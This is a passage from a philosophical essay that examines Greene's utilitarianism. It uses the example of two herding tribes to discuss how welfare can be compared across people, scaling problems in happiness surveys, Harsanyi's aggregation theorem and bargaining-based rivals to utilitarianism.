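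The first part of the reply is fair, since the objection offers the tribes no alternative. The suggestion about joining the discussion is less helpful. The hermit could get a hearing by saying that she would be miserable without the shrine. But she would then have to give it up if her neighbours showed that she would soon get over the loss, even though she never believed that its importance depended on her feelings. She would also have a reason to exaggerate her misery, as would everyone else with a custom to protect.

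Her neighbours might do better to ask what she would accept in return for moving the shrine. She may refuse any amount of comfort but agree if they rebuild it on higher ground and admit they had no right to the old site. Both sides could be satisfied with that trade without measuring their gains and losses in happiness.

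## Comparing and measuring welfare across people

The hermit and her neighbours could strike a bargain without measuring anything, because each side judged its own gain. When no bargain suits everyone, a utilitarian has to compare one side's gain with the other's loss. Agreeing about welfare isn't enough to make that comparison, because two tribes might both accept that only the quality of experience counts and still not know whether a hungry winter is worse for a northerner than for a southerner.

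Suppose two groups of equal size have to choose one of three policies, and everyone rates each policy from 0 to 10 according to how good life would be under it. The table shows each group's average scores, both on the original scale and rescaled so that the group's worst policy gets 0, its best gets 1, and the other falls proportionally in between.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Group 1, stretched | Group 2, stretched | Stretched sum |
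|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| C | 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Policy A has the highest total on the reported scores, and policy B has the highest total on the stretched scores. Nobody changed their mind about any policy between the two calculations, so the choice of scale decides the dispute.

Group 2's scores may lie close together because the policies make little difference to its members, or because they care as much as group 1 does but come from a place where people think it vulgar to call anything a 10 or a 0. The reported scores are a good guide only if the policies really matter less to group 2.

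Let one of group 2's points be worth *k* of group 1's. If they move from A to B, group 1 loses two points and group 2 gains one, so B is better than A if *k* is more than 2. If they move from B to C, group 1 loses six points and group 2 gains half a point, so C is better than B only if *k* is more than 12. Adding the reported scores sets *k* at 1. Stretching them sets it at about 5.3, which is group 1's range of 8 divided by group 2's range of 1.5. The groups only need to know whether *k* is below 2, between 2 and 12, or above 12.

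### Why choices do not reveal the unit

An ordinal ranking inferred from people's choices is not enough to find *k*, because it records only the order in which someone prefers things. Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C, and the numbers 9, 7 and 1 represent this correctly, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Adding ordinal numbers across people is pointless, because whoever picks the numbers can make any of the three policies win.

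In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to learn more about people's preferences from their choices between lotteries. Suppose the members of group 1 don't mind whether they get B for certain or a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of A and a 25 per cent chance of C. B is then three quarters of the way up from C to A in their preferences. If a person's choices between lotteries are consistent enough, we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average. These numbers are her von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, and Harsanyi used utilities of this kind in his theorems in favour of adding.

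A person's choices between lotteries show how large one gap in her preferences is compared with another. They don't determine where the numbers start or how large the unit is, just as the weather doesn't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. Utilities of 9, 7 and 1 predict the same choices as 90, 70 and 10. The starting point doesn't matter to a utilitarian, because adding the same amount to all of one group's numbers raises every policy's total equally. But multiplying one group's numbers by ten changes *k* tenfold, so the choice of unit matters.

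So even perfect knowledge of what both groups would choose does not determine *k*. It also does not rank the three policies, since every move from one to another makes one group worse off.

### Robbins and the Brahmin

Bentham wrote that one might as well try to add 20 apples to 20 pears as one man's happiness to another's, in a passage that opens Binmore's *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (2009). The economist Lionel Robbins made this a central problem for his profession. A popular argument for redistribution held that an extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* explains that Robbins objected in 1932 that nobody can test how large one person's satisfaction is compared with another's. For all anyone can show, a rich man might get far more out of his money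 than a poor man would.

In a short 1938 article, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Robbins described how he came to this view, recalling a story about an Indian official who explained Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as a man of the lowest caste. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could think of no way to prove him wrong. He quoted the nineteenth-century economist W. S. Jevons: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind." People can examine their own minds and watch what others do, but neither shows them how much somebody else feels.

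The Brahmin could accept impartiality, the principle that equal amounts of happiness count equally whoever has them, and claim only that he has more. To answer him, utilitarians therefore need a further assumption about how much happiness people are capable of.

Robbins wanted economists who compare welfare between people to state their assumptions openly. They should say that taxing the rich to help the poor raises total satisfaction *if* people have an equal capacity for it, and admit that their reason for assuming equal capacity is more ethical than scientific. He described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism", and he thought that political calculations that don't treat people as equal are in most cases "morally revolting". Writers often report that he thought such comparisons meaningless and wanted to ban them, but Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained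 from Taxes* quotes enough of his 1938 article to show that this is a myth.

Some of his contemporaries thought he had set the standard for science too high. L. M. Fraser replied in 1932 that all social relations involve uncertainty of this kind, and T. W. Hutchison suggested in 1938 that one could in principle test how different people react to the same things. Fraser's reply seems right for large differences. Nobody can prove that a man with a crushed hand is suffering more than a woman with a mosquito bite, but anyone who applied that doubt consistently could not believe that other people feel anything at all. Fraser's reply doesn't show, however, that anyone can tell whether *k* is 1.8 or 2.2.

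Other economists tried to do without the comparisons. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is advisable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. The appeal is that each person judges her own gain or loss. But Tibor Scitovsky soon showed that a move from one state to another can pass the test, and so can the move back. Ian Little added that recommending a change because the winners *could* compensate the losers, when perhaps nobody will, is a value judgement. Scarantino concludes that the attempt to free economic advice of value judgements failed, and Robbins agreed.

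### Ways to fix the scale

To compare welfare across people, Greene relies mainly on empathy and a shared human nature (pp. 163-164). He describes a boy called Kammu in eighth-century Japan who is happy that the water has returned to his well. Readers understand this at once. If Kammu is instead happy to find two dead ladybirds, they are puzzled, but only because they assume that he feels what they feel about ice cream. Greene concludes that different things make different people happy but that happiness is the same thing for everyone, and he thinks that denying this would take very radical doubt.

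Even if he is right, feelings of the same kind can differ in strength. Empathy lets us rank a broken kneecap above a mosquito bite, whoever has them, but group 1 can't use it to judge whether group 2's half a point matters. Empathy is also least reliable in disputes, where Greene most needs it. Even the people in the finger-pressing experiment, who had no quarrel with each other, underestimated how hard they were pressing.

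Empathy helps even less if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that if all we have are people's rankings, we can say whether someone is at the top of her ranking, at the bottom, or in between, but can't compare two people who are both in between. Imagining myself in your place, with your preferences, tells me what you would choose, but not whether your preferences are better satisfied than mine. Hausman recognises that people compare each other's welfare every day. This is easier to explain if welfare is something other than the satisfaction of preferences, which gives Greene a reason to prefer an account of welfare based on experience.

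The method in the stretched columns, which economists call relative utilitarianism, gives everybody the same range, from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, and then adds up the scores. It needs no information about how strongly anyone feels. This makes it harder to cheat because, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, nobody can overshadow everyone else by reporting enormous numbers. Economists have also derived the method from general principles about how a group's ranking should depend on its members' preferences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists six earlier derivations and adds its own.

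Equal ranges are fair in the way that equal votes are, but both ignore how much each person has at stake. If one herder stands to lose his farm and another dislikes the colour of a gate, the method treats the two stakes as equally large.

The result also depends on which options are on the list. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with noticing that adding or removing an option that everyone considers worse than another can change the winner. Suppose somebody proposes policy D, burning the pasture, and both groups give it 0. Group 1's scores now run from 0 to 9 and group 2's from 0 to 6.5.

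| Policy | Group 1, stretched | Group 2, stretched | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.11 | 1 | 1.11 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A now beats B, although nobody wants to burn anything, so Group 1 would have good reason to propose the idea. The groups could prevent this by scaling each group's scores between the best and worst lives it can imagine, rather than between the best and worst policies on the list, but they would then have to agree that both groups' worst imaginable lives are equally bad.

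Self-reports are the simplest source of a common scale, since a researcher can treat one person's 7 as the same as another's. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) shows that this assumes everyone turns feelings into answers in the same way. If they do, anyone who reports a higher number is happier, so the researcher has already assumed that comparisons between people are possible.

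Finally, the tribes could follow Robbins and choose the weights openly on moral grounds. They might agree that a year of hunger counts the same whoever suffers it, and measure other things against that. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops the mathematics of a similar idea, defining utilities as comparable when they share a unit of measurement. A shared unit gives the sums a clear meaning, but the tribes would still have to accept that one unit matters as much to a southerner as to a northerner.

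### Comparison without objective value

Someone who denies objective value can still believe that some people feel worse than others. Whether a man with a broken kneecap feels worse than a woman in a hammock is a question about their minds, and it can have an answer even if nothing is truly right or wrong. Greene can therefore use empathy and self-reports as evidence, as long as he uses them to measure experience.

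Greene's position is weaker where evidence runs out and people must adopt a convention, as they do with equal ranges or moral weights. A realist could tell the Brahmin that people's interests truly deserve equal weight and that he may not claim an advantage nobody can check. Greene can only look for a reason the Brahmin would accept. A fairly good one is that if the Brahmin may claim to feel ten times as much, so may everybody else, and the claims cancel out or grow without limit. People who want a usable standard therefore have reason to treat everyone's capacity to feel as equal unless there is strong evidence otherwise, whatever they privately believe about themselves.

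This would not settle *k* for groups 1 and 2, because they could agree that people have an equal capacity for happiness and still disagree about what group 2's narrow range of scores means. Once they have seen the scores, each group will want the convention that favours it. They would probably have to agree on the scale before they knew which policy it would support, which is difficult for groups that have been fighting about grazing for years.

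### Good enough for general patterns

Greene thinks philosophers have made too much of the difficulty of measuring happiness and comparing it across people (pp. 164-166). He imagines Ricardo, in hospital with a broken kneecap, and Beatriz, reading the news in her hammock. Asked how they feel on a scale of 1 to 10, Ricardo says 2 and Beatriz says 8. These answers could be inaccurate, since Ricardo may be putting on a brave face, and Beatriz may be hiding some torment or avoiding the highest scores. Greene concludes that measurements of happiness are estimates, and whether an estimate is good enough depends on its purpose.

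A society needs to know what tends to make people happier, but rarely exactly how happy one person is. Greene's example is that losing a job often devastates people in ways that go far beyond the lost pay, while a drop in income from $220,000 to $200,000 usually does little harm. He thinks this is enough to inform a decision about whether to raise taxes to create jobs. He expects brain scans to refine the measurements one day without changing much. In defense of asking people how happy they are, he repeats the psychologist Dan Gilbert's remark that an optometrist finds the right lenses by asking patients how things look. He adds that everyone who cares about happiness at all needs to measure it, so the difficulty isn't unique to utilitarians.

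The example of the three policies partly supports him. Policy B is best for any *k* between 2 and 12, so two people who disagreed widely about *k* could still agree on B. Amartya Sen made a similar point by asking whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, which nobody needs a precise scale to answer. Sen proposed ranking one option above another only when it comes out ahead on every reasonable way of weighting people. A council that followed his proposal would get some answers from rough estimates but no answer in closer cases. Greene's standard would then lose one of the advantages he claimed for it, that it can resolve every dispute.

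Rough measurement works only if the errors are mostly random, so that averaging over thousands of people removes most of them. If a whole tribe teaches its children never to boast, every member's score is too low, and surveying more of them doesn't help. Greene is right that everybody shares the measurement problem, but a northerner who cares mainly about property rights can put up with a vague idea of happiness much more easily than someone who wants happiness to overrule property rights.

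### How rescaling can reverse a finding

Even general patterns may depend on the scale. Bond and Lang (2019) make the best-known argument for this in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Many surveys ask whether people are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers code the answers as 3, 2 and 1. This assumes that the step from "not too" to "pretty" is as large as the step from "pretty" to "very".

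Suppose that in one town of ten people, four say they are very happy, four pretty happy and two not too happy. In another town of ten, everyone says they are pretty happy. With the usual coding of 3, 2 and 1, the mixed town averages 2.2 and the uniform town 2. But the step from "pretty" to "very" may be only a quarter as large as the step below it. The codes should then be 2.25, 2 and 1, and the mixed town averages 1.9, so the uniform town is happier. Both codings preserve the order of the answers, and nothing in the answers is a reason to prefer one coding.

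If the mixed town had no unhappy people, no recoding of this kind could rank it lower, because it would do at least as well at every level of the scale. Bond and Lang argue that even this isn't enough to compare average happiness. "Very happy" covers a wide range, and Bond pointed out to Purdue University (2019) that people who give the same answer can differ in intensity, so researchers also have to assume something about how happiness varies within each answer.

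In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang tested nine well-known results and found that none could be established without such assumptions. The results include the findings that happiness falls and then rises with age, that disability lowers it, that some countries are happier than others, and that women's happiness has declined. Another is the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country but countries don't become happier as they grow richer. They show that whether the paradox exists depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve, like height, or a lopsided one, like income, in which a few people have far more than most.

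This is a serious problem for Greene, because a utilitarian must add up people's welfare. Other researchers have noted that recoding can't change which group has the happier median person. But a median ignores how miserable the most miserable people are, which matters a great deal to a utilitarian.

### How people actually use the scale

The main reply to Bond and Lang is that a recoding can be possible without being plausible. In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people's satisfaction with their job, home or health predicts whether they later leave it or do something else to change it. The relationship is close to a straight line. Each step down the scale raises the chance of such action by about the same amount, as one would expect if the steps were about equal in size. This isn't proof, since a straight line could also appear if people use the scale unevenly and their feelings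 affect their behaviour unevenly in a way that happens to compensate.

For the June 2026 version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) had 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then drag sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. They scored each person's spacing from 0, for even steps, to 1, for a scale on which one step covers the whole distance. The average was about 0.17 among people who had understood the task. About 36 per cent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods gave similar averages, mostly between 0.12 and 0.17. The two towns in the example above would change places only at a score above 0.33, about twice the average.

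Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 papers on well-being in leading economics journals. Some recoding of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60 per cent of them. When only recodings about as uneven as people's actual answers were allowed, the share fell to about 25 per cent. These more plausible recodings reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates that a paper's conclusions relied on. In the top five journals, estimates based on scales of trust or willingness to take risks were easier to reverse than those about well-being. Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested Bond's concern that people who give the same answer may differ in satisfaction. They asked people to rate their satisfaction on both a numbered scale and a continuous one, and got nearly identical results.

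So Greene can be fairly confident about the direction of large effects. Utilitarians also need to know the size of effects, because they have to trade one thing off against another, and the size estimates were much less stable. In data on more than 1.2 million Americans, no recoding of the satisfaction scale could make unemployment look good for people. If the steps on the scale are evenly spaced, an unemployed person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to be as satisfied as before. Plausible recodings gave figures from $186,000 to $312,000.

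Greene's claim that losing a job harms people far more than the lost pay alone would is correct anywhere in that range. His use of such findings to decide how much tax is worth paying for how many jobs is less secure. A programme that costs $250,000 for each job it saves would be worth the tax at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so two sides could disagree about it without either misreporting the data.

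All of this concerns how far apart the numbers are for a given person. Groups 1 and 2 need to know whether different people use the numbers alike, and there is less evidence on that. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that personal characteristics together explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in how people spaced the numbers, though educated people and white people spaced them slightly more evenly. The British and American averages didn't differ significantly. These results are encouraging, since differences unrelated to group membership tend to cancel out in large averages. But the sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed in place, so the task couldn't reveal whether a group treats a 6 as high praise. Britain and the United States are also fairly similar. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), which compares countries' survey answers with the feelings their people express online,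 warns that scales that look the same may work differently across cultures, and that translation and habits of answering also affect the results.

One reason to think survey answers can be compared across people is that respondents want the researcher to understand them. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* tentatively defends the view that people therefore use the numbers as they expect others to, with equal steps between the numbers and similar end points. This is plausible for people who share a culture and have seen a lot of surveys, but less so for tribes who have just met, since each will guess at what others mean from its own customs.

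Researchers can check how each group uses the scale by asking everyone to rate the same described lives. Suppose group 1 gives a terrible winter a 1 and an excellent year a 9, while group 2 gives the same winter 4.5 and the same year 6.5. Group 1 uses eight points for a difference that group 2 covers in two, so one of group 2's points is worth four of group 1's, and policy B is best. The method depends on both groups seeing the same amount of good in the described lives. If the excellent year is that of a herder who eats well behind his own fence, a northerner may picture contentment and a southerner loneliness. The researchers would then mistake a difference in values for a difference in how the groups use numbers, and correct for it.

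## Why add welfare up rather than divide it by another rule

Even if the tribes agree on what welfare is, can measure it, and accept that a unit of it matters as much to a southerner as to a northerner, they still need a rule for turning several people's welfare into one ranking of options. Utilitarians add the welfare up. Greene thinks people arrive at this rule partly through impartiality, which he explains partly with a story about a chest of gold.

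### Ten rogues and a thousand coins

Greene imagines ten completely selfish people who come across a chest of a thousand identical gold coins (p. 200). They all fight equally well, so anyone who attacks the others might win a large share but might also end up with no coins, or dead. Anyone who got less than the rest would have a reason to fight for more. Greene concludes that a hundred coins each is the only stable division, so people who don't care about fairness can still arrive at a split most people would call fair.

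Dividing the coins equally may not produce the most welfare. Suppose one of the rogues has a sick child and gets 3 units of welfare from each coin, which she can spend on medicine, while the other nine get 1 unit per coin. A hundred coins each produces 1,200 units. Giving her the whole chest produces 3,000, but the other nine have no reason to let her have it, because she fights no better than they do. Equal shares would produce the most welfare if everyone benefited from coins in the same way and each extra coin added less welfare than the last. That is often roughly true of money, but these rogues would split the chest equally even if it were false.

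When strength is unequal, the story supports neither equal shares nor the largest total. A rogue with the only pistol can demand 900 coins and leave the rest to share a hundred. Nobody would gain by fighting him, so this division is stable for the same reason as the equal one. Even equal strength doesn't make equal shares stable if the rogues can form gangs, and Greene's herders already belong to gangs of this kind. Six rogues can outfight the other four and take about 167 coins each. The four can then tempt two of the six to change sides by offering them 200 each, which leaves 150 for each of the four. Another such offer can undo any division.

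Greene doesn't rely much on the story, since he notes that the ten could understand that their positions are symmetrical and still remain rogues (p. 201). His other explanation, that other people seem as special to themselves as I do to myself, is a better source of impartiality. But someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight still has to decide how to combine them.

### Three plans for the pasture

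The northerners and southerners can divide the new pasture under any of three plans. The numbers are the welfare each tribe gains compared with continuing to fight.

| Plan | Northerners | Southerners | Total | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| R | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 | 4.5 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Utilitarians choose P because it has the largest total. Someone who wants to help whichever tribe is worse off chooses R. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would settle on the option with the largest product of their gains, which is Q. Moving from P to Q cuts the northerners' gain by 40 per cent and quadruples the southerners'. Moving from Q to R cuts the northerners' gain by a quarter and raises the southerners' by only an eighth.

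All three rules are impartial, since swapping the tribes' numbers in any plan leaves its total, product and smaller gain unchanged. A southerner can therefore reject P without claiming that he matters more than a northerner.

Nash's rule also works without a common unit. If each southern unit turned out to be worth three northern ones, the products would be 30, 72 and 60.75, and Q would still come first. The totals would become 13, 18 and 18, which would move P from best to worst.

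The best practical reason to add is that the tribes will have more than one dispute. Suppose they face two decisions like this one, and in the second the southerners stand to gain 10. Each tribe ends up with 11 if they add both times, 10 if they use Nash's rule, and 9 if they always help the worse-off tribe. Tribes that expect to be on each side about equally often therefore both do better by agreeing to add, and neither has to think that adding is morally correct. A tribe could accept this argument even when it loses. The argument fails when the same tribe keeps losing, as a small minority may, or when the tribe that won the first time won't keep the agreement the second time.

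Payments could also make P acceptable to the southerners. If the northerners could hand over 4 of their 10 units without waste, the tribes would have 6 and 5, which is better than Q for the southerners and just as good for the northerners. The tribes could then choose the plan by adding up welfare and use some other rule to share the proceeds. Sheep can be used to compensate herders for lost grass, but many of the Israelis and Palestinians whom Ginges and Atran surveyed were angered by offers to pay for what they held sacred.

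### Choosing as if one could be anybody

Harsanyi tried to show that an impartial person has to add welfare up, whether or not the disputes even out. In *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking* (1953), he suggested that someone judges a society impartially if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of being each person in it. If the tribes are the same size, a person choosing between the three plans has an even chance of being a northerner or a southerner. He can expect 5.5 units of welfare on average under P, 5 under Q and 4.5 under R. A rational person who wants the best prospects for himself will choose P. For a fixed number of people, the plan with the highest average also has the highest total.

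The argument assumes that the observer follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in which people maximise the average value of the possible results. It also assumes that he can compare life as a northerner, with a northerner's tastes, to life as a southerner, with a southerner's tastes. Finally, it assumes that what he would want for himself in this imaginary position is also what is morally best.

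Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a conclusion closer to R. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. He thought they would guard against the worst position, because they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy and would be choosing once, for their whole lives. The resulting rule, which he called the difference principle, allows inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst-off. Harsanyi replied that someone who always judged options by their worst possible outcome would never cross a road. Rawls agreed that this would be a foolish rule for everyday choices, but he thought the choice of a society's principles was exceptional.

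So two people can both choose impartially and still disagree because one is more cautious. It is also unclear why the southerners should care. If they get 1 unit under P, we can hardly tell them they gambled and lost, because they were never going to be northerners.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Two years later, Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) gave an argument that does not rely on an imaginary observer. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* states the argument's assumptions, which concern lotteries over possible outcomes for a fixed group of people.

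1. Each person's ranking of lotteries meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for consistent choice, so numbers can represent it in such a way that the better lottery always has the higher average.
2. The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are all things considered, meets the same conditions.
3. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

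Harsanyi proved that the overall value of any outcome must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers. A simplified version of the proof uses two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the northerners 8 and the southerners nothing, and tails gives the southerners 6 and the northerners nothing. In the second, heads gives the northerners 8 and the southerners 6, and tails gives nobody anything. Each toss is worth an average of 4 to the northerners and 3 to the southerners, so neither tribe prefers one to the other. By the third assumption, the two tosses are equally good overall.

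By the second assumption, the overall value of a toss is the average of the values of its two results. If the outcome where nobody gets anything has a value of zero, the value of giving the tribes 8 and 6 together must equal the value of giving the northerners 8 alone plus the value of giving the southerners 6 alone. The same holds for any other numbers, so overall value is always a northern part plus a southern part. Each part is proportional to the tribe's number. An even chance of 8 or nothing is worth as much to the northerners as 4 for certain, so 4 must contribute half as much to overall value as 8. Overall value is therefore the northerners' number times one weight plus the southerners' number times another, and the third assumption makes both weights positive.

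Someone who values equality will object to the claim that the two tosses are equally good. In the first, one tribe always ends up with everything. In the second, the tribes prosper or fail together, and an egalitarian may think that better even though each tribe's prospects are the same in both. Greaves notes that people who think equality is good in itself have a principled reason to reject the third assumption.

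That assumption is also doubtful when people disagree about facts. Suppose each tribe thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, that victory is worth 10 and that defeat costs 6. Each then expects 6.8 units from fighting, which is more than it would get under Q. If the overall ranking has to respect what everyone prefers, it must put war above Q. But the tribes can't both have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and whatever the true odds are, war produces a total of 4 while Q produces 10. Mongin and d'Aspremont, whom Greaves cites, argue that individuals are the authority on their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Greene's tribes would therefore have to agree about the likely consequences before anyone could apply the theorem to their disputes.

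The theorem also leaves the weights open, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes its results as "weighted utilitarian" rules. If each northern unit counts once and each southern unit counts *w* times, P is best when *w* is below about 1.33, Q when it is between 1.33 and 3, and R when it is above 3. The theorem is therefore compatible with all three plans. To reach ordinary utilitarianism, the tribes have to put their numbers on a common scale and give equal weight to equal amounts. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if people knew enough about the individuals concerned, but would otherwise depend on value judgements.

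### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen and Weymark raised an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi's numbers represent people's choices between lotteries, and the gaps between them may reflect both how well people's lives go and how they feel about risk.

Suppose every herder is cautious and considers 2.5 units of welfare for certain as good as an even chance of 10 or nothing. More generally, suppose the number that represents a herder's choices is the square root of his welfare. Adding these numbers gives 4.16 for P, 4.45 for Q and 4.24 for R, so Q comes first, although P has the most welfare. Harsanyi's theorem applies to these herders, but the resulting rule gives priority to people with less welfare, as prioritarians recommend. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs the further claim that his numbers measure welfare.

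Greaves thinks this objection is much less serious than most commentators believe. She argues that when Bentham and Mill wrote about the sum of happiness, words like "happiness" and "well-being" had no single precise scale. People could say that one life was better for someone than another, but their use of the words didn't settle how much better. Harsanyi was therefore free to settle it by looking at choices between lotteries, because there was no earlier quantity that his measure could get wrong. On this view, saying that my herders have a welfare of 10 and choose as if it were the square root of 10 has no clear meaning until someone explains where the 10 came from.

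This reply works for people who define welfare by preferences. It is less useful to Greene, who would measure happiness by asking people how they feel. A scale based on their answers doesn't depend on choices between lotteries, so it could differ from one that does, in the way Sen and Weymark describe. If he used those choices to define his scale instead, he could rely on Harsanyi's theorem, but shared human experience would then help him much less in comparing one person's welfare with another's.

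### Tossing a coin for the ram

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the overall ranking should treat risk as a rational individual does. If a council has one prize ram to give away, and it would do two herders, Ada and Ben, equal good, then giving it to Ada is as good as giving it to Ben. By Harsanyi's second assumption, tossing a coin must also be equally good, since the value of a toss is the average of two equal values. But many people think the council should toss the coin rather than simply give Ada the ram, because the toss gives Ben a fair chance.

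Harsanyi answered that lotteries are useful only for practical reasons, such as preventing officials from favouring their friends. That explains much of their appeal, but perhaps not all of it, since people often toss a coin when nobody suspects favouritism.

Another reply starts from the moment after the toss, when Ada has won but the council has not yet handed over the ram. If tossing is valuable because it gives both herders a chance from now on, the council should toss again, and keep tossing forever. Defenders of the coin have to answer that Ben has already had his chance, which means that the past matters. The philosopher John Broome therefore suggests describing the outcomes more fully. "Ada gets the ram after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ada gets the ram because the council picked her", and the second may be worse because it treats Ben unfairly. Preferring the toss then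 no longer conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. But if the unfairness makes the outcome worse without reducing Ben's welfare, then fairness matters in itself, which a utilitarian can't accept.

### Terms that people could bargain for

Several philosophers and economists have tried to base morality on what people would agree to and, like Greene, do not appeal to objective value. In a note to the story of the coins, Greene refers readers to one of them, the philosopher David Gauthier (p. 374).

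Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) treats moral rules as terms that self-interested people would accept in a fair bargain. Each person first claims the most he could get, and the parties then choose the option whose largest proportional concession is smallest. The northerners could get at most 10 and the southerners at most 4.5. Under P the southerners would give up 78 per cent of their claim, and under R the northerners would give up 55 per cent of theirs. Under Q the largest concession is the northerners' 40 per cent, so the tribes should choose Q. Gauthier also argues that people benefit from being the kind who keep such agreements, because others will then be willing to make agreements with them.

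The result of a bargain depends on what happens without one. Suppose the northerners would win a war and gain 5 from it, while the southerners would gain nothing. P then improves on war by 5 for the northerners and 1 for the southerners, so the product is 5. Q improves on it by 1 for the northerners and 4 for the southerners, so the product is 4. The northerners would rather fight than accept R. Nash's rule now leads to P, because the stronger tribe can threaten the weaker one. Gauthier tries to prevent this by ruling out advantages that people get by making others worse off. This makes the bargain fairer, but the northerners will ask why they should give up their strongest advantage. Gauthier answers that nobody willingly keeps terms extracted by force, which is most convincing where the northerners can't always check that the southerners are complying.

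In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore argues that ideas of fairness evolved because they help people choose among the many ways of living together that nobody would gain by abandoning. Without an outside power to enforce agreements, he says, people will share gains in fixed proportions that depend on their culture. Q exactly fits a custom of giving northerners three units for every two that go to southerners, and R exactly fits a custom of giving them equal amounts. Where an outside power can hold the losers to the deal, Binmore expects people to add up welfare, as Harsanyi said. This gives Greene some support, since courts and governments can enforce a decision that leaves one side worse off than it might have been. But tribes that have only just met may have neither an enforcer nor a common custom to set the proportions.

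The closest rival to Greene's proposal is probably Michael Moehler's in *Minimal Morality* (2018). Moehler leaves communities free to live by their own moralities and offers a thinner set of rules for conflicts between people who share no moral ideals. If there is enough to go round, everyone must be able to reach a minimum standard of living. Above that, people divide the gains according to their bargaining strength. If the minimum is 2 units, the tribes must exclude P and will end up with Q, even when the northerners are strong enough to insist on P.

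These theories give each tribe its own reason to take part, which Greene finds hard to do. They work worst for people who have little to bargain with. Gauthier accepts that his morality doesn't cover animals or people too disabled to contribute, because others gain nothing by cooperating with them, whereas utilitarians count the welfare of these animals and people like anybody else's. A northerner who would press Greene's button to spare a stranger's kneecap cares about people who can do nothing for him, so he may find a morality based purely on bargaining too cold.

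### Fairness and the choice of partners

Bargaining theories have to explain why people who never signed a contract behave as though they had. Baumard, André and Sperber, in *A mutualistic approach to morality* (2013), compare this with the puzzle of how living things could look designed without a designer, and give an evolutionary answer. Our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners in joint work such as hunting. Anyone who offered partners too little lost them to others, and anyone who offered too much was exploited. The best strategy was to share the costs and benefits of cooperation impartially, and natural selection gave people a sense of fairness that leads them to do this.

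This improves on the story of the coins because it doesn't require people to be equally good at fighting, only that each has somewhere else to go. It also explains some features of fairness that aiming for the largest total doesn't. In the economic games that Baumard and colleagues review, people take account of effort, talent and who has a right to what. People think they owe a beggar a few coins but not half their wealth, even though half would help him far more. They also think those who contributed more to a joint project should get more from it, even if others would benefit more.

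Greene argues that everyone can see the point of making people happier. If this account is right, everyone may also see the point of sharing in proportion to contribution, so that principle could compete with happiness as a value all the tribes share. Northerners appeal to it when they talk about crops, and southerners when they talk about lazy workers. The tribes would still disagree about what counts as a contribution. The mechanism also works best where people can choose their partners, and tribes that have moved onto the same pasture cannot.

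An evolutionary explanation of fairness doesn't show that people should be fair in this sense, but that hardly matters for Greene's purposes, because he is looking for values people will accept.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls objected that utilitarians treat choices between people as though they were choices within one life. A person can sensibly go through a painful operation for better health later, because the same person suffers and benefits. When the tribes choose P over Q, the southerners give up 3 units so that the northerners can have 4 more, and nobody enjoys the net gain of 1. Nagel makes this objection to Greene, and also complains that Greene equates impartiality with maximising happiness. Rawls and Kant had other ideas of what it means to consider everyone equally.

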